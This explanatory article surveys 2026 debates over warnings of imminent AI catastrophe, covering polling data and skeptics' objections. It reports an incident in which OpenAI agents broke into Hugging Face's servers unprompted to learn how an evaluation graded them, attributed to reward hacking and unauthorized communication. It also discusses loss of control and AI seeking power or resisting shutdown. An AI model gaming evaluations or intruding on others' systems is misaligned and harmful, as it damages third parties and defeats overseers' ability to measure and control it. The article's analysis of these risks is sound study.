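# Skepticism toward warnings of imminent AI danger, and the claim that the warnings serve other aims

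## The warnings, and four different doubts about them

Many researchers, politicians, journalists and members of the public doubt the warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could soon cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. The warnings come from academics and campaigners, but also from executives and employees of the companies that build the most capable systems, which is unusual for an industry. Some doubters think the danger does not exist, and some think it is many decades away. Some think the harm AI already does deserves the attention instead, and some suspect that the people giving the warnings are trying to sell something. People often mix these doubts together in public argument, but a reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

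### What the warnings are about

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic is a *frontier developer*, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named three risks: people could lose control of AI systems, people could misuse them for cyberattacks or bioterrorism, and the technology could seriously disrupt the economy. Discussions of extinction involve the first two risks but rarely the third. In misuse, the system does what a malicious user wants, so the danger depends largely on who gets access and how much more damage the system lets that person do. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them, which can happen without a malicious user.

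Extinction is the worst possible result of either route. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A cyberattack that closed hospitals for months, or even a pandemic that killed tens of millions, would be catastrophic but not existential, since the survivors could recover. The distinction matters for sorting skeptics because some doubt that AI will cause extinction but still worry about its misuse. Franzen (2026), for example, wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about some people using it "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

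### The warnings from 2015 to December 2026

In January 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity's survival. They asked for research on how to build AI systems that do what people want and how to keep control over them. They set no deadline, and they stressed the benefits of AI, including a possible end to disease and poverty. Max Tegmark, who circulated the letter, wanted a text that both sides of the debate could sign. Some saw superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as an existential risk, while others, like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, thought one-sided press coverage was giving their field a bad name.

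More than 30,000 people signed the institute's next famous letter, in March 2023, calling on all AI laboratories to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter divided the people who worry about AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, recount how other researchers who work on AI's risks to society objected that the signatories paid too much attention to speculative risks and overlooked harms the industry was already causing. Amodei has a different objection. Looking back in 2026, he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little use for the extra months.

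On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They named no date and no remedy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, signed it, as did Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The replies already contained most of today's doubts. Some skeptics pointed to failed predictions about AI, such as those about self-driving cars. Others, including critics at Human Rights Watch, wanted scientists to deal with known risks first. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that the talk of danger came from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Newspaper writers asked whether the signatories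 wanted publicity or regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that bind them for their own benefit.

Amodei's public warnings became more urgent in January 2026, when he published a 38-page essay. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) summarized it as warning that civilization faced imminent "real danger" unless people intervened quickly.

The dispute reached a mass audience that September. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent a total of three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing toward AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives" (Associated Press, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger still works at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct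 and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). A later *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios reported that the warning drew 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. It also noted that Coxon was a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for only four months.

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. Since roughly that summer, he wrote, AI had been speeding up the construction of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei conceded that the attack injured no one and did minimal economic damage. He fears a more capable swarm that is just as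 disobedient, so his argument depends on a forecast about capability as well as on the incident. He proposes three steps short of a halt. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states.

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and also promised to admit evaluators. Musk, who by then headed a rival developer, wrote "Dario is right." The Indian Express article *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also listed Hassabis as a supporter. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the essay and called the danger a "hoax", the L.A. Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. But before the end of the month he signed an accord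 with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits.

The warnings continued in November, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and that House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. By December 4, Senator Bernie Sanders was calling AI a national emergency and had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A new group, Irreplaceable, had also begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart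 Russell comparing the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Legislators had still not agreed on which core ideas to put into law.

### How soon is soon

An *imminent threat* is a danger of catastrophe that the speaker says will arise within years, roughly by the early 2030s. All the recent speakers sound as if they mean this, but they give dates for different things.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe, but far short of extinction. Eli Lifland, co-founder of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives a timeframe for the loss of control itself. He is very worried that humanity might no longer control its future "within three to 12 months",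 as quoted by The Business Times in *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Hinton's timeframe is for the last chance to act. He warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left, according to Common Dreams in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Someone who thinks the window for prevention closes in 2027 may expect the disaster itself much later, so a quiet 2028 would not prove them wrong.

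In the thread that The Free Press Journal excerpted in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon attributed that date to the people who build AI, who he said think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger put the probability of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent, an estimate a person can hold while expecting humanity to survive. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience in November that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, which sets a horizon of a human lifetime. Amodei has also put the chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, with no date attached. Outsiders should be able to judge, at least roughly, whether Amodei was right about swarms by the end of 2027, but they will not be able to judge Christiano's claim for decades.

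### Four doubts

The columnist in The Business Times, writing after Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, saw three possibilities: the people who warn could be spectacularly wrong, they could be exaggerating for relevance or funding, or they could be right. The second is about the speakers' motives and the other two are about whether the danger is real, so someone could exaggerate for money and still turn out to be right. It is therefore safer to sort the doubts by what each one denies.

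One kind of doubter denies the danger. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) separate denialists, who reject the idea that the dangers exist, from skeptics, who grant some potential for harm but question its extent. They believe both groups are mistaken and arrange the objections by type of error, so their survey is more useful as a catalogue of objections than as a verdict on them. An engineer might read Coxon's posts and be sure that he means every word, but also be sure that people will always be able to switch off the data centers on which AI systems run. She would think Coxon sincere but wrong, and would have no need to accuse anyone of anything.

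Other skeptics accept the danger but doubt that it is close. In a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, the computer scientist Michael Littman said that raising awareness was fine, but that designing specific safeguards seemed to him rather like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He said the changes that lead to superhuman intelligence take time. One can believe this without thinking that the people giving the warnings are lying or that present harms should take priority. This doubt can also become outdated as AI advances. Amodei reasons in a similar way. He thinks that slowing down was pointless in 2023 but is necessary in 2026, and he gives the change in the models as his reason.

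Someone can also accept that the danger is real and near but rank it below the harm AI does to people now through biased decisions, surveillance or fraud. This ranking often rests on a low estimate of the danger, but it doesn't have to. Bristow and colleagues point out that researchers differ in their values independently of the probabilities they assign. Some want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while others give priority to those who already carry most of society's burdens. A lawyer who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 at one in twenty may still spend her career on clients whom an algorithm has wrongly refused credit, because she thinks she owes them more. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered this kind of objection in 2023 by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. That is a fair reply about societies,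 but the lawyer still has to choose how to spend her limited working hours.

The remaining doubt is about the speakers' motives. A *motive argument* is any argument that listeners should discount a warning because the speaker gains from it. In the strong version, the speaker does not believe the warning. In the weaker version, he believes it, but it also serves another aim. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, needs only the weaker version. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Even the strong version does not show that there is no danger. Suppose a smoke alarm salesman tells a homeowner that her wiring will start a fire, though he has not looked at it. If the wiring is faulty, she would be foolish to ignore it just because he was insincere.

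People of very different politics have questioned the motives behind the warnings. Critics on the left, including Gebru, pointed in 2023 to the money behind them. On the right, Trump accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel". David Sacks, a technology investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, speaks for part of the industry as well as for the administration's side. He told the companies in September to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", arguing that they would face enormous liability if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. His argument assumes that the products could enable such an attack, so he accepts at least the danger of misuse while doubting that the motive is pure. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the laboratories was no "marketing stunt" and that many executives play it down in public, which would be the opposite of the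 exaggeration that skeptics usually suspect. Outsiders have no way to check what he heard in private.

The doubts occur together more often than logic requires. Bristow and colleagues trace many of the quarrels, including whether to assume good faith in people who warn of the danger, to an underlying disagreement about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Someone who finds the danger absurd, unlike someone who finds it plausible, needs another explanation for why an executive keeps talking about it, and profit is the most obvious one. Two readers of Amodei's essay can therefore argue about his honesty when their underlying disagreement is about how likely the danger is.

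## What the public believes about the danger and about those who warn of it

Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that distrusting the heads of AI companies does not usually mean dismissing warnings about AI. Large majorities of Americans fear what AI could do, and equally large majorities distrust the people who run the companies building it.

### Fear and distrust together

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on September 30, found that 73 percent of American adults were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 74 percent of adults had "not so much" trust in the leaders of AI companies or none at all (45 percent had none).

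Quinnipiac reported the two answers separately, but the figures imply that between 47 and 73 percent of respondents are concerned and also distrust the leaders. Since 73 percent are concerned, 27 percent are not or gave no answer. Even if all of those 27 percent distrust the leaders, the rest of the 74 percent who distrust them, or 47 percent of respondents, must be people who are concerned. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 54 percent. Finding the exact share would require a cross-tabulation, which splits the answers to one question by the answers to another.

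Other polls found the same combination that month. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted between September 16 and 18, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and respondents tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on September 20. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 percent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Fifty-five percent thought a slowdown would be good, and 13 percent thought it would be bad. In October, the Associated Press and the research center NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast". Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also reports that about eight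 in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Much of this fear concerns misuse. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The CBS respondents leaned the same way. This helps explain the combination of fear and distrust, because someone who is afraid of what people will do with AI has reason to be wary of the people who control it.

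### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

People who distrust a company's leaders may still believe its warnings. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15 (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026), starting the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. It asked whether staff at AI laboratories truly feared that AI would kill everyone or were saying so as marketing for their products. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26 percent chose marketing.

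Public First also polled in Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. People in all six countries leaned toward thinking the warnings were sincere, according to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, an article on the Romanian news site Digi24. More than half the adults in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "destroy humanity", and the share was close to two-thirds in every country except Spain and Germany. Support for pausing development ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in the United Kingdom. These are all rich Western democracies, and opinion elsewhere may differ. A KPMG study of 17 countries, cited in Axios' *Exclusive poll* in 2023, found that confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI ranged from 45 percent in the United Kingdom to 86 percent in China.

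The 26 percent figure comes from a question about laboratory staff such as Coxon and Hubinger, although Landymore describes it as a question about AI leaders. People may well trust a researcher who resigns more than a chief executive. Respondents also had to choose between belief and marketing, which left no good answer for someone who thinks that Amodei is both truly frightened and glad of the publicity. That view is the weaker motive argument, the one Karpf makes. The result therefore gives some indication of how many people suspect outright insincerity, but little of how many suspect mixed motives.

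Taken at face value, the 26 and 74 percent figures from Politico and Quinnipiac would mean that at least 48 percent of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies without dismissing the warnings as marketing. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different samples and refer to different speakers. But the error would have to be very large for most of the people who distrust the leaders to also dismiss the warnings.

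Two older polls address the question less directly. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), based on interviews with 2,064 adults in May, asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or to make tasks easier. These questions were about promotion rather than warnings, though, and a person who thinks a company wants power could take its warnings as either a sales pitch or an unintended admission.

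Eileen Yam, who directs the Pew Research Center's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that only 21 percent of the people Pew asked thought AI was "being made a bigger deal" than it really is. Thirty-six percent thought the descriptions were about right, and 36 percent thought AI was being made too small a deal. The claim that AI is mostly hype was thus a minority view a year before the warnings of 2026, although Pew asked about AI in general and not about catastrophe.

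People may believe a warning is sincere and still not be persuaded by it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested arguments for AI safety rules, including mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Respondents supported the rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a voter can favor regulating AI companies while doubting what Amodei says about extinction. The arguments were weak where they appealed to other people's warnings, which did not make a plausible case for worrying.

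### Who the skeptics are

Republicans are more skeptical than Democrats, but most of them see some danger too. In the Politico poll, 60 percent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. In each group, 17 percent thought that outcome almost certain. Trump's voters were more likely to describe the laboratory staff's fears as marketing. They were also almost evenly split between pausing development (44 percent) and continuing it (40 percent), while Harris's voters preferred a pause by 58 percent to 28 percent.

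Much of the party gap is in how strongly people feel. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, found that 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. Including those who were "somewhat concerned", the figures were 89 and 78 percent. CBS concluded in September that views did not closely follow age or party. The gap could still widen now that Trump has called the danger a hoax. He did so partway through Public First's survey.

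Young adults are the most negative about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June and July survey of 1,320 adults, found that 47 percent of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. This may reflect worry about jobs and schooling more than about extinction. In Quinnipiac's March poll, where people rated their concern about AI in general, the share who were very concerned was similar among Gen Z (35 percent) and baby boomers (39 percent).

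Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, sees the six-country results as a typical technology panic, with few bad effects today but great fear of the future. He noted that in every country but Spain, a third or more of the respondents had rarely or never used AI, and he expects fear to ease as people gain experience with it. Annenberg's figures lend some support to his view. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to have a negative effect on the country and 9 percent a positive one, while heavy users were evenly split, at 29 percent each.

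But the difference does not show that using AI calms people, since those who dislike it may avoid it. Young adults also fit Chilson's explanation badly, because they are more negative than older adults but much more likely to use AI. And in Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who felt they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Familiarity may reassure some people, but heavy users are still evenly divided.

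### How opinion has moved since 2023

Americans already feared AI and distrusted technology executives three years before Coxon resigned. In July 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution. Axios reported that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and that 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate it. The one-sentence statement on extinction had appeared less than two months earlier, so these voters could already have heard warnings from the industry.

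Comparing that poll with Quinnipiac's 73 and 74 percent is risky because the questions differ. Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. Since the overall share barely changed between those years, older people as a group became somewhat less negative.

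The September warnings seem to have had little effect on general opinion of AI. Sixty-nine percent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, yet the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose only from 36 percent in August to 39 percent, a change no larger than the poll's margin of error. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, and was 53 percent at the end of September. Most of the decline in opinion came before the most dramatic warnings. Fear of extinction may have changed more, but measuring that would require asking the same question about extinction before and after the warnings.

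### How far to trust the numbers

The share of Americans who "fear extinction" depends heavily on what the pollster asks. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) starts from an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, which asked 1,770 adults how likely various outcomes were. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* lists those outcomes. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on a survey a year later in which ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate several risks. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and Jain (2026) discussed the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

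| What respondents said | Poll | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 63% | The Blaze |
| Somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% | Android Central |
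| High risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% | Jain |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 17% | The Blaze |

Some of this spread is expected, since a person can be concerned about a 2 percent risk without calling it "likely". But the YouGov and Argument questions are nearly the same, and the answers differ by 26 points. One poll sampled all adults and the other registered voters, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

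One possible reason is that people tend to agree with dramatic statements when they come in a list. In the YouGov survey, 60 percent also thought it likely that AI would help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change. Similarly, in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59 percent agreed that AI would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed" and 66 percent that it would let humanity "push beyond its current limits". A respondent can consistently believe both, but when majorities agree with predictions of both the best and the worst outcomes, many of them may only mean that AI will be important.

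Poll results also depend on the subject asked about and the answers offered. Wisconsin asked about using AI "in science and technology", and more people thought it would make life better for the average person (45 percent) than worse (35 percent). When Quinnipiac asked about daily life, the negative answer was more common. On policy, Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing, and 48 percent wanted a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down.

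Pollsters also collect answers from people who have barely thought about the question. Annenberg interviewed most of its panel twice, about four months apart, and measured how well the first answers matched the second. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often respondents said they used AI. So opinions about AI in general are reasonably firm, or at least about as stable as people's reports of their own habits. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and views on that are probably less settled, since most people have no experience to draw on and many draw on films instead. Yam recalled that a notable share of the people who described AI's risks to Pew in their own words mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The most common worry in those answers was the loss of human abilities and social connections.

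Many people who call the risk likely also do not treat it as urgent. Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and says opinion could then change fast. A skeptic could answer that the respondents never really believed extinction was likely. The poll cannot show which explanation is right, and it predates the September warnings, which may have made AI a higher priority for voters.

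People who feel resigned could give the same answers. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, about its October poll. He brought up *Terminator* himself but worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

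## Why some experts doubt that the danger is near

Experts who doubt that AI will soon cause a catastrophe mostly object to a particular step in the reasoning behind the warnings, and whether they are right does not depend on who gives the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning for how people could lose control of AI. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so the system may pursue a goal that differs from theirs. Almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running and gather resources. If it can also improve its own abilities, it may soon become far more intelligent than people, who will then be unable to correct it or switch it off.

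If a skeptic refutes one of these steps, the argument fails, at least for as long as that step does not hold. The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss this way, because it does not require a system that has its own goals or is generally more intelligent than people.

### Language models and human-level intelligence

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but disagrees with both of them about the danger. He argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting the next word or part of a word in huge amounts of text, and text leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world by watching and touching it. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. A system without that knowledge cannot predict the effects of its actions well, so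 it cannot plan well either. If human-level intelligence requires such planning, and only a system with human-level intelligence would be dangerous, then larger language models will not bring the danger closer.

LeCun has also offered a calculation, which assumes that every token has a small chance *e* of taking an answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. An answer of *n* tokens then stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course about 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 5,000 tokens less than 1 percent of the time.

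The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. A model can recover from a mistake by rereading its work, running its code and fixing what fails. OpenAI's agents worked long enough and well enough to break into Hugging Face's servers, which would be hard to explain if their errors piled up as the formula predicts. Developers also train their systems on images and on feedback from completed tasks, so a limit on what text alone can teach may not apply to those systems.

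LeCun has kept his view and acted on it by leaving Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops world models, systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. If he succeeds, his objection to language models will no longer be a reason to think human-level intelligence is far away.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also thinks that developers are not close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that perform well across as wide a range of tasks as people do. His 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* repeats a list of language models' failures that he drew up in the summer of 2025. According to the list, the models failed at telling time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. They also made things up, struggled with unfamiliar situations and had no stable model of the world. He wrote that developers had no principled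 solution to any of these problems, and that expecting them to solve all of them within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief".

But Marcus considers present systems unsafe. He thinks governments have begun to use unreliable AI in war, where its errors could speed up a conflict and cause thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths. He also wants society to work much harder on AI safety, because even 10 to 20 years would be little time to prepare for AGI. Someone who agrees with him about timing could still support many of the measures that the people giving warnings want.

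Some of the best evidence for his concern about reliability comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he described his team's tests of models that three frontier developers had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, so a company could give it only those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30 percent of the time, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan found that the usual benchmarks do not distinguish between these two cases.

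However, unreliability gives less protection against attacks than against job losses. An agent that fails at nine tasks out of ten would make a poor employee, but if it attempted a thousand break-ins at that rate, about a hundred would succeed. Parts of Marcus's list are also out of date. A year before the attack on Hugging Face, he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention. The attack suggests that a system can do serious unapproved work on its own while it still has some of the weaknesses on his list, though it does not prove that AGI is near.

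It is also possible to believe that AGI is close or already here and still reject the danger. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has argued at times that we may already have something like AGI. Interviewed by Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that owes its prominence to science fiction, and compared it to aliens landing tomorrow. The comparison is weak, since companies are trying to build AGI and none is trying to bring aliens here.

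### The objection to the word "AI"

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that "AI" is a misleading marketing term for a mixture of techniques that automate different tasks, such as transcribing speech, sorting job applications or producing text. In their view, a text generator strings likely words together, and its readers supply the meaning. If the techniques have little in common and none of them understands anything, there is no single thing called AI that is steadily becoming more intelligent and could one day rival humanity.

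Loaded words affect how people judge events. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for calling OpenAI's agents a civilization, and for writing that they formed a "conspiracy" and that some "sacrificed" themselves. After its own investigation, OpenAI attributed their behavior to extreme persistence, unauthorized communication and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend). Olson points out that there is no evidence that the agents felt anything or understood death.

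But whatever words we use to describe the agents, they broke into the servers. The warning is also easy to restate without the disputed vocabulary: a program given a task may run code on other people's computers in ways that nobody approved, and a more capable program may do more damage before anyone stops it. This could happen even if the program does not understand what it is doing. Bender and Hanna's argument works better against claims that AI systems have minds, or that progress in one technique will carry over to all the others.

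Bender has not softened her position. Philip Ball's essay *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 2026) reports that she deplored "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" after Coxon resigned. In this view, journalists believe industry insiders whether those insiders promote AI or fear it, and treat critics as token opposition. Ball goes further, writing that the real counterargument concerns how the industry frames the subject rather than any probability. He has a point about who gets airtime, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe still needs some idea of how probable it is.

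### Self-improvement and diminishing returns

Many of the most alarming forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement. Swoboda and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could set off an "intelligence explosion". But the ability to self-improve is not enough to cause one. Suppose a system's first round of work on itself adds 10 points to some measure of its ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The system would keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. There would be no such limit if each round added more than the last.

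In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people should expect diminishing returns. Ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A single slow stage can also hold up a whole research process, however fast the other stages become. Computing needs energy and materials too, and in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance. Thorstad concludes that a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence would be extraordinary, and that the philosophers who predict it have not offered strong enough evidence for it.

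Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept the figure about chips but interpret it differently. Transistor density kept doubling for decades because the number of researchers grew along with the difficulty. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a human researcher, but a company could start thousands of copies of an AI researcher as soon as it had the chips to run them. The main question is then whether research effort can grow faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad's evidence comes from a period when people did almost all of the research, so it is a weaker guide to a future in which AI does much of it.

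Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic grants that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without human help and may never do so, but warns that it could happen before most institutions are prepared.

An eightfold increase in code does not speed up progress by the same factor, because coding is only part of the work. Narayanan estimates that before AI, writing and debugging code took up only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing and maintaining it, and taking responsibility for the result. If AI reduced the coding time to zero and everything else took as long as before, a team would finish its projects only 1.5 times as fast. This is an example of Thorstad's point about slow stages, and it holds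 until AI takes over the other stages as well.

Narayanan also objects that "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. It could mean a program that automatically tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, which researchers have had for years, or it could mean AI that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world who improve AI. He expects progress mainly on goals such as speed and efficiency, where a computer can check the result. Creativity is much harder to check, and he describes his explanations for why AI lags in it as hypotheses that still need testing.

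Even if Thorstad and Narayanan are right, some of the warnings still apply. The swarm that Amodei fears would not need to be superintelligent, and the ordinary progress both skeptics expect might be enough to produce it.

### Whether an intelligent system would seek power

LeCun also has a reason for calm that would hold even if he were wrong about language models. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have that wish because natural selection favored it in their ancestors, who competed in social groups. AI systems have no such history, so one could be extremely intelligent without wanting to rule anyone. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is more optimistic still. Swoboda and colleagues quote her as saying she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail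 to care about human values.

The best reply to LeCun and Zador is consistent with what they say about evolution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that a system can seek power without having a taste for it. A system whose goal is to cure a disease cannot do so once someone has turned it off, and more computers and money would help it. The same is true of almost any other goal. As for Mitchell's hope, a system might know well what people value, as a con man does, and still not act on those values.

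The Hugging Face attack is evidence for a modest version of this reply. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, recount that the agents hacked the company to find out how an evaluation was grading them. That can be explained without supposing that the agents wanted to dominate, yet they still broke into another company's servers. But chasing a test score is very different from resisting shutdown or gathering lasting power, so the attack does little to confirm the more frightening predictions.

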